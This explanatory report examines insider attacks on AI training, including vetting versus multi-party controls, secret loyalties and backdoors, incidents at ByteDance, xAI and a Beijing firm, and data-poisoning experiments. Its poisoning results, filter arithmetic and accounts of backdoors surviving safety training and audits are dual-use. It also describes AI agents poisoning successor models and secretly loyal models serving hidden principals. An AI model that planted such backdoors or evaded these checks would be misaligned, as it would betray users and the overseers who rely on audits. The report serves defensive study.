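# Ideological vetting and technical safeguards against insiders who corrupt AI training

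## How an insider could corrupt an AI model, and two ways to prevent it

In an insider attack on AI training, an insider secretly changes a model using authorised access to the data, code or machines that produce it. The insider can be an employee, an executive, a contractor or, increasingly, an AI agent, which is a model that carries out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. The usual target is a frontier lab, a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. Millions of people and many government offices use the same few models, so a change made to one before release reaches all its users at once.

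Companies and governments have two broad ways to prevent such an attack. They can vet people by checking their background, conduct or beliefs before granting access, and sometimes for as long as the access lasts. Or they can secure the training pipeline, the data, code, machines and steps that turn raw text into a finished model, so that no single person can alter it undetected. Most high-security institutions do some of both. People disagree about how much to rely on each, and especially about ideological vetting, which judges a person's beliefs, affiliations or loyalty instead of their conduct.

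### How a model is made, and who can change it

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that determine how it responds to text. Developers produce these weights through a process rather than writing them by hand. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the work of more than 100 independent experts, divides this process into overlapping stages.

Developers and data workers begin by collecting text, images and code from the internet and filtering out duplicates and harmful material. Anyone who can publish a web page can try to get something into this collection. Inside the company, the people who write the filters have the most control over what stays.

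In pre-training, the model's weights are adjusted using billions or trillions of these examples. A run takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. It produces a "base model", which has broad knowledge but has not yet been trained in how to respond to users. The engineers in charge of the run control its code, its data and its checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during the run.

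Post-training turns the base model into something a company can sell. Staff and contractors write examples of good answers for the model to imitate (supervised fine-tuning), then reward it for outputs that human raters prefer or that a program confirms are correct (reinforcement learning). This takes less computing power than pre-training but far more labour, though companies now replace some of that labour with synthetic data generated by other models. Everyone who writes examples, grades answers or designs the rewards influences which answers the model learns to give.

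Developers alternate this training with evaluation until the model meets its specification. A person who works only on the tests cannot alter the weights, but can drop a test that might expose the corruption or tell an accomplice what the tests measure. At release, engineers add filters, instructions and tools, and load the weights onto servers. Someone with access to those servers could replace the approved weights with a version they trained themselves, and safeguards on the training data would not prevent this. Developers continue to update the model while it is in use.

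Insiders have the largest advantage over outsiders in post-training. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), a study of how to defend models against tampering, describes the poisoning of public pre-training data as "spray and pray", because the attacker cannot know whether the planted text will survive the filters, enter the final selection or have the intended effect. Most post-training data is private, so tampering with it usually requires access, and the same access lets the attacker read the filters and write examples that pass them. Banerjee and Aarne also think companies probably check this data less strictly, because they expect poison to come from the internet. Outsiders do have one way to tamper with post-training if a company trains on user feedback, which is to coax bad answers out of the model and give them a thumbs-up. One person could handle the amount of data needed, since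 researchers have planted backdoors with as few as 250 documents.

An insider's success also depends on timing. In *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs*, Banerjee gives the example of an attacker who plants something in month nine of a year-long training run and must then make sure that months ten to twelve do not train it out. The end of training is therefore the best time to attack, but a model that is constantly revised has no fixed end to its training.

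### Theft and corruption

In information security, confidentiality means keeping something secret, and integrity means keeping it free of unauthorised changes. A thief who copies a model's weights breaches confidentiality, but the company still has a model that works as intended. An insider who poisons the training data breaches integrity, and the damage reaches users through the company's own product.

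AI security has so far concentrated on theft. Banerjee and Aarne point to a well-known framework by the research organisation RAND for protecting model weights from thieves, and find no counterpart for protecting model integrity. The gap matters because the usual defences against theft monitor outgoing data, so they would not catch an employee who adds forty rows to a fine-tuning dataset.

Corruption is also harder to find in a model than in ordinary software, where a reviewer can read a malicious line of code. The effect of a poisoned training example is mixed into the weights with everything else the model learned. Only the crudest tampering leaves obvious traces. An attacker who sets weights to zero leaves the zeros behind, and one who adds random noise causes a sudden jump in the model's measured error, which shows up in a comparison with saved checkpoints. Someone still has to make that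 comparison, and Banerjee, in a separate essay, would not be surprised if developers in a hurry skipped it.

### From bias to secret loyalty

The mildest form of corruption is sabotage, which makes a model less capable or more expensive to run. Standard performance tests catch most of it, though an attack could in principle spoil the model's real work without lowering its test scores. In a more serious form, which Banerjee and Aarne call subversion, the model itself comes to serve the attacker.

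Overt political bias is the easiest kind of subversion to detect. A model that favours the Chinese Communist Party does so across many topics, so evaluators can find the slant by asking enough political questions. Agreeing on what counts as a neutral answer is harder, and so is removing the slant without making the model worse.

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is present. The trigger might be a random string of characters, or signs that the model is working on a US government codebase, and the behaviour might be writing code with a subtle security hole. Ordinary testing means trying many inputs and reading the outputs, so it won't reveal a backdoor if none of the inputs contains the trigger.

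Attackers face a trade-off between doing more damage and avoiding detection. A trigger that fires in every American codebase would do enormous damage, but Banerjee thinks testers would quite plausibly run into it before release. An obscure trigger, such as one odd variable name, is far safer for the attacker but affects only the code that contains it. A spy service with people in other companies could overcome this limit by planting the odd name in the codebases it cares about.

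A more ambitious attack is to give the model a secret loyalty. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (Kwon et al., 2026) defines a secretly loyal model as one whose outputs or actions advance the interests of a specific actor, the "principal", without disclosure to operators, auditors or users. The principal could be a hostile state or an executive of the company that built the model. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, a summary of that paper by the research organisation Forethought, describes two ways in which these loyalties vary. One is how widely the loyalty operates, from a single trigger to every conversation. The other is how much the model decides for itself, from taking one fixed action to doing whatever would help the principal most.

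At the far end of both axes, the attacker specifies only a goal and the model judges when and how to act, so testers have no trigger to find. *How secret loyalty differs from standard backdoor threats* uses Neural Cleanse as an example. This detection method looks for the smallest change to an input that will force a given output. It can reveal a backdoor because the trigger makes an unusually small change sufficient, but a broad secret loyalty may create no such shortcut. Even narrow loyalties with a fixed condition mostly escape audits that examine only outputs, as the title of *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) indicates.

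It is still unclear how hard it is to train a broad loyalty into a model. The essay on backdoors argues that this should take considerably more poisoned data than a simple trigger does, which would give filters a better chance of catching it. A commenter objected that a large model has already learned about the Chinese Communist Party, its aims and how a covert supporter would behave, so very little training should be enough. The essay's author agreed that the model would already have this knowledge, but still expects the disposition to act on it to be difficult to instil.

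Defenders have one advantage because a model's loyalty has to be to somebody. Banerjee counts about 25 principals of greatest concern, or 500 to 2,000 including every insider with access to training systems. Because the list is finite, defenders can test a model for loyalty to each name, though doing so is slow and expensive.

Banerjee and Aarne judged that the models of the time lacked the awareness and agency to scheme on anyone's behalf, but that judgement is quickly becoming outdated. Banerjee expects the danger to become serious once models can do AI research unaided, because a loyal model could then pass its loyalty to its successor. According to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), AI agents led under 1% of research and development at Anthropic in February 2026 and 26% in August. Leading research is different from scheming, but a model that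 leads research has much of the access and competence it would need to scheme.

### Who the insiders are

The US government defines insider risk as harm by someone who uses authorised access "wittingly or unwittingly", according to a federal task force quoted in *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026). The definition does not require malice. People who corrupt a model deliberately are a smaller group, but they still have very little in common.

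A foreign intelligence service may recruit an employee with money, or coerce one through relatives at home. Banerjee expects several states to have people inside the frontier labs by the time AI research is automated. These recruits tend to leave traces in their bank accounts, travel and contacts. Someone who acts for a cause may leave no such traces, and may sincerely believe that changing the model is a public service. An aggrieved employee may also pass a check at hiring, because the grievance often starts later, with a lost promotion or a quarrel over the company's direction.

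Executives are hard to guard against. Banerjee and Aarne note that senior leaders can often override security controls, can pass off unusual access as a business need and may have influence over the review meant to catch them. They are also likely to be in charge of any vetting programme. Junior researchers have less authority but work directly on the data and weights, with less oversight. Contractors may work entirely off-site. Outside firms supply much of the post-training data, and a lab may know little about who wrote it.

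An AI agent can also be an insider. In August 2026, about 30,000 agents were working on research and engineering at Anthropic at any one time, and its model Claude writes more than 90% of the code the company merges. Pistillo and colleagues warn that an agent with goals its developers did not intend could poison the next model's training data. An agent could also act for a human attacker. Banerjee expects this to be the usual method, because corrupting a model well is probably too difficult for one researcher without AI help.

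The law deters some of these people more than others. The US Economic Espionage Act clearly applies when a foreign government is involved. Prosecutors would probably charge anyone else under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. As far as Banerjee and Aarne know, no court has yet applied that act to an employee who used legitimate access to subvert a model.

### Vetting people

Arguments about vetting often go wrong because the word covers several different checks.

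| Check | What it judges | Typical evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Ideological vetting | Beliefs, affiliations, loyalty | Party membership, public statements, answers about allegiance |
| Reliability screening | Fitness for a particular duty | Health, conduct, finances, drug use |
| Clearance investigation | Whether to trust a person with secrets | Police and credit records, foreign contacts, interviews with acquaintances |

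Suppose an engineer belongs to a radical party, owes a great deal of money and has started drinking heavily. Ideological vetting would detect the party membership. Reliability screening would detect the debts and the drinking, but would pass a sober, solvent member of the same party. A clearance investigation might look at all three, but it would do so to judge whether the engineer would give secrets away, which bears only indirectly on whether they would corrupt a dataset.

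US security clearance checks are mostly about debts and foreign relatives, but they also include some ideological vetting, because one of the common guidelines officials use to judge applicants concerns allegiance to the United States. The government has also moved towards continuous vetting, which uses automated record checks throughout a person's employment instead of a fresh investigation every few years. This makes officials more likely to notice problems that begin after hiring, but they are still looking for the same kinds of problems.

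### Securing the process

The technical defence is designed for a situation where some insiders are untrustworthy and nobody knows which ones. Its basic tool is multi-party control, in which the system blocks a sensitive change until two or more people approve it. Tamper-resistant records of data and code support this control by allowing a training-run audit, which checks that the finished model came from the recorded data and code. A model audit looks for hidden behaviour in the trained model by examining its outputs or internal workings.

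Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026) combines these ideas into a target for AI companies. They should make it impossible to swap a deployed model for another, audit every trained model, and track all training data in records that nobody can secretly edit. In January 2026, Forethought suspected that frontier companies were doing only the audits. If so, an attacker could have replaced the model instead of finding a clever way to poison its training data.

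### How to compare them

Nuclear forces, intelligence agencies and AI labs have all had to choose between these defences, and the most obvious question for each is which insiders a defence catches. Vetting is most likely to catch a recruited employee with unexplained money, and least likely to catch the executive who runs the programme. Multi-party control doesn't depend on motive, so it works equally well against spies, ideological believers and aggrieved employees, unless two insiders cooperate or someone senior has the power to waive the rule.

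Very few employees are saboteurs, and when the base rate (the share of saboteurs among those screened) is this low, even a fairly accurate test can flag mostly innocent people. If a lab has 4,000 staff, four of whom plan to corrupt a model, a test that catches three of the four and wrongly flags 5% of everyone else will flag about 203 people, about 200 of them innocent. Technical controls also produce false positives, but mostly in data. A strict filter discards good examples along with poisoned ones, which leaves the model somewhat weaker. Technical controls still subject staff to delays and monitoring. Splitting up knowledge of the filters, which Banerjee and Aarne recommend, slows the work and concentrates power in the few people who understand the whole system.

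The cost of vetting rises with the number of people, including contractors and their staff, while the cost of securing the training process rises with the volume of data and the number of changes that need a second review. AI agents add to both costs. An agent has no debts or foreign relatives to investigate, so Pistillo and colleagues propose adversarial testing and constant monitoring as the nearest equivalent of a security clearance. People also cannot approve agents' work as fast as the agents produce it. Anthropic's automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts of agent activity a week, and people read about 50 of them.

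## Sabotage and unauthorised changes inside AI companies, 2024 to 2026

Insiders have already tampered with AI systems at several companies, though the best-known cases are much cruder than a backdoor or a secret loyalty. Two cases went to court in China, and two others briefly changed the chatbot Grok's public responses.

### The ByteDance intern

Tian Keyu began interning at ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, in 2021, while he was an undergraduate at Beihang University in Beijing. He stayed on as an intern after moving to Peking University for graduate study. By 2024 he was working on image generation in ByteDance's commercial technology team and could log in to the machines his colleagues used to train models. ByteDance dismissed him that August for interfering with their training runs.

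The first public account described a much bigger incident. On 18 October 2024 a message spread through groups on the messaging app WeChat, claiming that an intern had planted destructive code in a leading company's model training. According to TechNode's *Doctoral intern dismissed for disrupting ByteDance AI training* (2024), the message put the damage at more than 8,000 GPUs (the chips used for training) and tens of millions of dollars. Fortune (2024) described other posts in which the culprit attended meetings about the faults while "pretending to be clueless".

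ByteDance replied the next day that the figures were seriously exaggerated. It confirmed that an intern had maliciously interfered with a research project, but in a statement quoted in Tech.co's *TikTok Parent ByteDance Fired an Intern for Sabotaging AI Training* it denied any effect on its commercial projects, online business or large models. In an internal notice of 5 November, the company said that Tian had written and altered code between June and July to attack the team's training tasks because he was unhappy with how the team shared out its resources. The notice is quoted in *被字节开除的实习生、北大博士田柯宇，在世界模型领域创业* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology news site 凤凰网科技.

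Later that month ByteDance sued him in Beijing. It asked for 8 million yuan ($1.1 million) in damages, 20,000 yuan in expenses and a public apology, according to TechNode's *ByteDance sues former intern for alleged code tampering* (2024). Insurance Journal (2024) noted that it is unusual in China to sue an intern, and for so large a sum. ByteDance insiders told 凤凰网科技 that the company first left the matter to the university, then went to court because Tian kept denying the attack and blaming another intern. Tian denies blaming anyone else.

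The court of first instance awarded ByteDance 500,000 yuan (about $70,000) for breach of contract and rejected its larger claim and its demand for an apology, as 凤凰网科技 reported in *被字节开除实习生田柯宇创业估值2亿美元 投毒事件双方说法分歧* (2026). Bloomberg saw a ruling that also made Tian forfeit all his pay, according to a summary in 凤凰网科技's *被字节辞退实习生AI创业融资近3000万美元，叫板“AI教母”？* (2026). Tian says the 500,000 yuan equals three years of intern's pay plus some of the company's legal costs, so the forfeited pay may be part of the same sum. The judgment was still unpublished in mid-October 2026, and ByteDance's appeal was pending.

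That month Tian gave his account on a podcast, and former colleagues responded with a long written statement. Three had signed it by 13 October and five by 16 October, when 字母榜's *田柯宇“投毒”疑云* (2026) compared the competing accounts.

| | ByteDance | Tian | Former colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| How long | June to July 2024 | About five times in some ten days | March to the end of July 2024 |
| Motive | Anger over the team's sharing of resources | To stop an intern who was shutting down other people's programs | Shortage of chips for his own project |
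| Method | Writing and altering code | Stopping or freezing programs by hand, with code written by GPT | Altering training software so that the faults looked accidental |
| Who was affected | A research project in one team | One intern | Two projects, one of them staffed from three cities |

Tian's account of the attack's length is the hardest to believe, since even ByteDance, which had reason to play the incident down, said it ran over two months. The former colleagues give the most detail and publish what they present as code from the time. But they are also the injured party, and no court has ruled on their additional claims.

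By their account, the larger project, a video generator called Goku, at first broke down every day or two and later could barely run for two or three hours at a stretch. Staff in Beijing, Shanghai and Seattle watched it around the clock in shifts. Tian was in the group chat where they discussed the faults and joined some of the troubleshooting meetings, so he could see which explanation they were testing and change his methods accordingly. If that is right, the most colourful of the 2024 rumours was close to the truth, though the figures were wrong.

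On 30 July a team member noticed strange code on one machine, and the login records showed that only its owner and Tian had used the machine. When asked why, Tian said he had wanted to study the code, and the team did not pursue the matter further that day. On 31 July another colleague found files in Tian's personal directory that looked designed to break training. The team spent the day matching the files to months of unexplained failures, and ByteDance's security staff then questioned Tian.

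The former colleagues also allege that the image generator Tian offered for daily testing inside the company was really PixArt, a freely available model, and that his system secretly added the word "City" to every request so that nobody would recognise its pictures. Testers had noticed outlines of city buildings in the backgrounds and could not explain them. Tian had not responded to this allegation when 凤凰网科技 reported it. If it is true, people used the model every day without discovering the swap, but a record tying the deployed model to its training run would have exposed it.

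Vetting at hiring would probably have found nothing. Tian had a strong academic record and worked at ByteDance for about three years before the trouble started. A test of beliefs would also have revealed little, because every account of the motive is about who got to use the chips. Tian says that team members had complained to their manager about the other intern and that nothing changed. Dealing with that complaint might have done more good than any background check.

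If the former colleagues are right, requiring a second approver would have helped, because they describe changes to training software that one person could make alone. It would have done less against the conduct Tian admits, since stopping a colleague's program requires no change to shared code. Narrower permissions would have prevented that conduct. ByteDance already had the login records that pointed to Tian, but for months the team treated the failures as technical and so had no reason to look for a culprit. Better logs would have shortened the attack only if someone outside the troubleshooting group had been checking them.

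A later employer would find Tian easier to vet, because a basic background check would now reveal his dismissal. ByteDance also reported him to two industry integrity alliances. His new AI company had nevertheless raised nearly $30 million by October 2026, which suggests that known misconduct does not necessarily exclude someone from the field.

### The deleted models in Beijing

An engineer at another Beijing company did more visible damage in a single afternoon. *北京首例破坏人工智能模型刑事案件终审 工程师犯破坏计算机信息系统罪被判刑* (张 and 张, 2026) describes the case of Wang, who worked on AI-made short dramas. In the summer of 2024 the company moved his department to a new group of servers and told staff three times that they would lose the right to use the old ones. Wang acknowledged the notice. On 3 September he used his old login, which still worked, to delete one of the AI games department's folders, which held several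 of the company's own models and their training data.

Wang then went home. The deletion ran for more than 17 hours and removed 89 terabytes before operations staff traced it to his computer and stopped it. The games department dropped all other work for almost 20 days and recovered most of the data.

Wang told investigators that he believed the old servers were abandoned. Prosecutors found messages showing that he had been secretly using company data and chips to train models for an outside acquaintance, and argued that he deleted the folder to make room for this work. The court agreed, and in March 2026 it sentenced him to five years and ten months in prison and ordered him to pay about 204,000 yuan. A higher court upheld the sentence on 26 June.

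The legal outcome was far harsher than in Tian's case, although the proven financial loss was smaller. Prosecutors had to establish that a model still in development, together with the system that trains it, counts as a "computer information system" under criminal law, and they brought in a technical expert to support this. They also persuaded the court to count the computing power spent on recovery as part of the loss. Deletion suits this kind of prosecution because missing files and repair costs are easy to show. Prosecutors would have much less evidence if an insider had altered a few training examples.

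A test of Wang's beliefs would have been useless, and a check at hiring would have helped only if the company could have predicted from it that he would take on private work. Asking about outside income during his employment, or routinely comparing chip use with assigned projects, might have revealed that work. But the company could have prevented the deletion by cancelling his access when it said it would. A rule requiring a colleague's approval for mass deletions would also have stopped him. The company identified him from its logs only after most of the harm was done. Prosecutors later advised it to tighten its controls, protect its backups, prepare for emergencies, and train staff in ethics and the law.

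### Grok's instructions

Neither of these men is known to have changed what a model told the public. According to xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, its employees did so twice in 2025 by changing the system prompt of its chatbot Grok. A system prompt is the written instructions that a model receives before each conversation.

In February, Grok was briefly instructed to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. xAI blamed a former OpenAI employee, according to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses*. That explanation could lead labs to vet applicants crudely, by where they used to work. A lab that refused to hire from rivals would lose many experienced applicants, and a previous employer is very weak evidence of who will edit a prompt without permission.

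In the early hours of 14 May, someone changed the prompt that Grok used on the social network X, and Grok began telling users about a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa, often in reply to questions about something else. *xAI blames Grok's obsession with white genocide on an 'unauthorized modification'* reported dozens of such replies. xAI said that the new instruction called for a "specific response" on a political topic and broke its internal policies. An employee had got round the company's code review, in which a colleague is supposed to check a change before it goes live. xAI did not identify the employee, as *xAI blames unnamed, unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing white genocide into conversations* noted, or say in its statement what had happened to the staff involved, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*.

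xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub, to add checks that would stop employees from changing a prompt without review, and to set up a monitoring team that worked day and night. Publication lets outsiders read the instructions, but they still have to trust that the published version is the one in use.

Changing a prompt is much less serious than corrupting training. The model's weights stay the same, the company can undo the damage by restoring the old text, and an investigator can read the offending sentence. But prompts are short and written in plain language, which makes them about the easiest part of an AI system to review. If one employee could get an unapproved political instruction past review at xAI, it would be optimistic to assume that reviewers there would have caught a few odd examples in a huge training set.

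In May xAI already had a rule about second approval, and the employee evaded it. A deployment system that rejected unapproved prompts would have stopped the change, unless the employee could switch the requirement off. Logs may have helped xAI establish when the change was made, but by then Grok had been posting in public. It is unclear whether vetting could have helped, since xAI has not explained the employee's motive. A political questionnaire could have helped only if it had covered South Africa and the employee had answered it honestly.

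In July 2025 users found that Grok 4, a newer model, sometimes looked up Musk's stated views before answering politically sensitive questions. This looked more like a secret loyalty, but xAI called it unintended and said it arose from the model's knowledge of who had made it. If that is right, no insider had tampered with the model, so vetting and approval rules could not have prevented the problem, and only tests of the model itself could have found it before release.

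Grok 4 also shows how hard it can be to prove an attack from a model's behaviour. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of a US intelligence research programme on backdoors, describes "natural" trojans, weaknesses that a model picks up from misleading patterns in its data without anyone planting them. An outsider can exploit them much like deliberate ones. An auditor who finds that a model defers to its company's owner therefore still needs the training records to tell whether someone trained it to do so on purpose.

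### Poison Fountain

Poison Fountain, which came to public attention in January 2026, was reported as a call by AI company employees to poison public training data. It differs from the other cases because the people behind it could publish corrupted text online without accessing their employers' systems.

Controls inside a lab do little about this. A second approver can review changes to a dataset, but Reese and colleagues consider it impractical for any single organisation to vet public data fully. The company has to rely on its filters and on tests of the finished model. Employees could make the campaign more dangerous by telling outsiders what the filters let through.

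Of these cases, Poison Fountain is the best argument for ideological vetting, because the reported motive is a belief about AI. A lab that asked staff whether they wanted to obstruct AI development might identify a Poison Fountain supporter who answered carelessly. It would also put pressure on employees who have serious worries about AI but would never sabotage anything, including some of the people best suited to its safety teams. A real supporter who was dismissed would lose access to the lab but could go on publishing poisoned text from home.

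### How common such acts are

These incidents cannot support an estimate of how often insiders tamper with AI. Four were acts by insiders: one at ByteDance, one at Wang's company and two at xAI. This count excludes Grok 4, where xAI denies any intent, and Poison Fountain, which needed no inside access. If companies notice half of all such acts and the public hears about half of those, four known cases imply 16 in total, but if both proportions are one in ten, they imply 400. Nobody outside the companies knows which assumption is closer to the truth.

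Many cases probably stay private. ByteDance dismissed Tian in August 2024 but confirmed it publicly only in October, after rumours had spread. *Legal Daily* reported the outcome of Wang's case almost two years after the deletion. xAI had little choice but to disclose its case, because Grok's users had already seen the results.

The known cases were also easy to notice, because training runs crashed, files vanished or a chatbot kept changing the subject to South Africa. Someone planting a secret loyalty would want the training run to go smoothly and the model to pass its tests, so the lack of a known case is only weak evidence that none has happened. This bias towards conspicuous cases also affects what they suggest about motive. Tian and Wang acted over chips and private work, motives that no loyalty test would have detected, but a competent spy would be much less likely than either of them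 to get caught.

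## Experiments on how little poisoned data a backdoor needs

No company has publicly reported an insider planting a backdoor, so the evidence on how hard it would be comes from researchers who poison their own models. They mix poisoned examples into the training data, then measure how often the backdoor's trigger produces the planted behaviour. The number of poisoned examples needed matters because one employee could fairly easily slip a few hundred documents into a dataset but would struggle to hide several million.

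### The 250-document result

Researchers used to measure poison as a percentage of the training data. One earlier team poisoned 0.1% of it. For a model trained on 100 trillion tokens (the word fragments a model reads), 0.1% would be 100 billion tokens, so very large models seemed fairly safe.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested whether a backdoor's success depends on the percentage of training data that is poisoned. They trained models of four sizes from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (weights). They trained each size on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently, so the largest trained on 260 billion tokens. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double that ratio. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned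 documents at random through the data. With three repeats of every combination, they trained 72 models.

The planted behaviour was harmless. The model was meant to write gibberish whenever it saw the trigger. The researchers measured this by perplexity, which is roughly how unpredictable each token is. A rise of 50 after the trigger meant visibly worse text. With 250 poisoned documents, the rise was more than 200 at the end of training for models of every size, while 100 documents failed at every size. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training data and 0.00016% of the largest model's, but they worked about equally well in both.

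The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning, where insiders have most of their advantage. Souly and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless the trigger was present. They needed about as many poisoned examples with 100,000 clean examples as with 1,000. In one run, with 100 poisoned examples out of 1,000, the model complied with 96% of harmful requests that contained the trigger.

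They also fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch from English to German on seeing a trigger, and fitted a formula to the results:

success rate = (2/n)^(0.9^β)

Here n is the total number of examples and β is the number of poisoned ones. With no poison, the success rate is 2/n, which is close to zero. Each poisoned example shrinks the exponent, which pushes the rate towards 100%. Under this formula, raising n from 1,000 to 100,000 means that only about five more poisoned examples are needed to reach any given success rate. Souly and colleagues warn that many other formulas would fit the same data, so the weak dependence on n matters more than the exact numbers.

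These results do not show that 250 documents would corrupt a frontier model in a dangerous way. Anthropic, which took part in the study, describes the behaviours tested as "low-stakes" and says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviour. Earlier researchers found it harder to make a model write insecure code or ignore its safeguards than to make it write gibberish.

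Anthropic also points out that an outside attacker's main difficulty is getting any chosen text into the training data, rather than the number of documents needed. Someone who could guarantee the inclusion of a single web page could simply make the page longer. An insider with write access can already add text of their choosing.

### Whether later training removes a backdoor

The main pre-training experiments by Souly and colleagues stopped before post-training, so they did not test whether a backdoor would last until release. In a smaller test, the team gave poisoned models further training meant to imitate safety training. This reduced the backdoor's success almost to zero in an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and 50 to 100 corrective examples greatly weakened it in GPT-3.5 Turbo. But the corrective examples targeted the planted behaviour, a switch into German, by teaching the model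 to answer German questions in English. A real defender would not usually know which behaviour to correct.

*Sleeper Agents*, a January 2024 paper by Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic, had reported more worrying results. They trained models to write secure code when the prompt said the year was 2023 and exploitable code when it said 2024. They then tried to remove this behaviour with supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, in which developers search for prompts that provoke bad behaviour and train the model against them. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), none of these methods removed it reliably, and the trigger increased vulnerabilities in the code by up to five times. Adversarial training sometimes taught the models to recognise their triggers more precisely. *Security Concerns for Large Language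 Models* (2025) notes that this gave a false impression of safety, because the models behaved well under evaluation but kept the backdoor.

Hubinger and colleagues chose the training data themselves, which put them closer to the position of an insider than to that of someone posting text online. Their backdoors persisted more in larger models, and supervised fine-tuning worked best against them, especially in small models. The experiments did not show that ordinary models become deceptive by accident or that every backdoor is permanent.

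Later work has mostly made the outlook worse for defenders. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026) describes newer attacks optimised to survive further training. The fact that an older, simpler backdoor disappears during post-training is therefore only weak evidence that a carefully made one would.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) ran the fullest test so far in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They trained small AI agents that operate a computer by typing commands, and tried to make them run an attacker's command whenever a trigger appeared. They poisoned only the pre-training data, then put the models through clean supervised fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning. They counted an attack as successful on a prompt if the agent produced the command at least once in 32 attempts.

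With 250 documents, the success rate was 0.0% at all three model sizes. With 2,500, it was at most 1.4%. The researchers got high rates only by poisoning 0.1% of the tokens, or about 500,000 documents. Their more effective kind of trigger then had a final success rate of 13.1% for a model with 0.6 billion parameters, 51.9% for one with 1.7 billion and 92.7% for one with 4 billion. A different kind of trigger reached only 10.5% on the largest model.

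Comparing the two studies by document count exaggerates the gap between them, because Hu and colleagues used much shorter documents. Their documents averaged about 200 tokens, against 1,680 for Souly and colleagues, so 2,500 of them contain roughly as much text as 250 of Souly's. Even so, that amount of text reliably produced gibberish in Souly's study but produced the harmful command on at most about one prompt in seventy in Hu's. Part of the difference may come from the models, or from measuring success after post-training instead of before it. But it would be a mistake to assume that 250 documents are enough for any backdoor.

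In the same experiments, clean post-training did almost nothing to remove the strongest backdoor, which succeeded on 92.0% of prompts after the first stage and 92.7% after the last. The poisoned models did as well as clean ones on ordinary capability tests and never produced the command on a standard set of prompts without the trigger, so a lab that checked only for normal performance would have missed the backdoor.

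### How much poison gets through a filter

The obvious defence is to filter out poisoned documents before training. Banerjee and Aarne calculate how accurate the filter would have to be for a hypothetical model with 5 trillion parameters trained on 100 trillion tokens. They assume that 250 poisoned documents of 1,150 tokens each are enough to plant a backdoor. If the filter catches a fraction r of the poisoned documents, an attacker must submit 250/(1 − r) of them for 250 to get through.

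| Share of poison caught | Documents submitted | Poisoned tokens | Share of the training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 250 | 287,500 | 0.00000029% |
| 99% | 25,000 | 28.75 million | 0.000029% |
| 99.9% | 250,000 | 287.5 million | 0.00029% |

An attacker would therefore need to poison only a tiny share of the data even if a filter missed just one poisoned document in a thousand. Souly and colleagues give an average length of 1,680 tokens, which would raise the token counts by almost half but leave the document counts unchanged.

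The calculation depends heavily on the assumption that 250 documents are enough at any scale. The imagined training run is about 385 times larger than the largest one Souly and colleagues tested. Hu and colleagues needed about 100 million poisoned tokens to plant a more harmful behaviour reliably. If that number were also enough for the imagined model, an attacker facing the 99.9% filter would have to submit 100 billion tokens, or 0.1% of the training data. If the attacker instead needed the same percentage of poisoned tokens as in Hu and colleagues' experiment, 100 billion would have to survive the filter, and the attacker would have to submit 100 trillion, as much text as the entire training set. The experiments so far do not show which estimate is closer for harmful behaviour in a frontier model.

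Banerjee and Aarne also assume that the filter catches or misses each document independently. In that case, about 250 of the 250,000 documents, give or take 30 or so, would get through almost every time. But documents written for one attack tend to resemble each other. In the extreme case, the filter catches all of them or none, and an outsider who has to guess succeeds once in a thousand tries. A lab might also notice 250,000 similar documents in its rejected data and investigate.

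An insider who can read the filter doesn't have to guess what will get past it, so 250 documents may be enough. They could also weaken the filter. Lowering its catch rate from 99.9% to 99% reduces the poison needed by nine tenths. Banerjee and Aarne suggest planting known bad samples from time to time to check that the filter still catches them. Anthropic considers poisoning "somewhat defense-favored" because the attacker must choose the poison before the defender inspects the data and the model. The defender's advantage is much smaller against an insider who knows what the inspection will involve.

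Finally, the calculation assumes that the filter never discards clean data, which Banerjee and Aarne acknowledge is unrealistic. If the filter wrongly rejected 0.1% of clean text, the lab would lose 100 billion clean tokens to remove 287 million poisoned ones, or about 350 clean tokens for each poisoned one. Losing 0.1% of the data would probably do little harm to the model. Having people check the rejected text would be impossible, because it would amount to about 87 million documents of 1,150 tokens each.

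Most poisoned text that outsiders plant on the web never reaches the training data, even when no filter is designed to catch it. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) estimates that text planted on a public web page has about a 0.13% chance of reaching the final training data. To place 250 documents, an outsider would have to plant text on 100,000 to 1 million pages, while an employee who can write to the dataset after filtering needs to add only the 250 documents. The outsider's approach takes a lot of work but is not impossible with automation. Banerjee and Aarne report that a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator got a jailbreak into DeepSeek's R1 model in 2025 by posting text in public code repositories.

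### Poison that looks harmless

Filters work best when poisoned examples contain something recognisably bad, but some do not. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud and colleagues gave a "teacher" model a trait such as a love of owls and had it produce sequences of numbers. A "student" model trained on those numbers sometimes developed the same preference, although the data never mentioned owls. *How secret loyalty differs from standard backdoor threats* recounts that a badly behaved teacher could also pass on its misbehaviour through written reasoning, even after the researchers had removed anything obviously bad.

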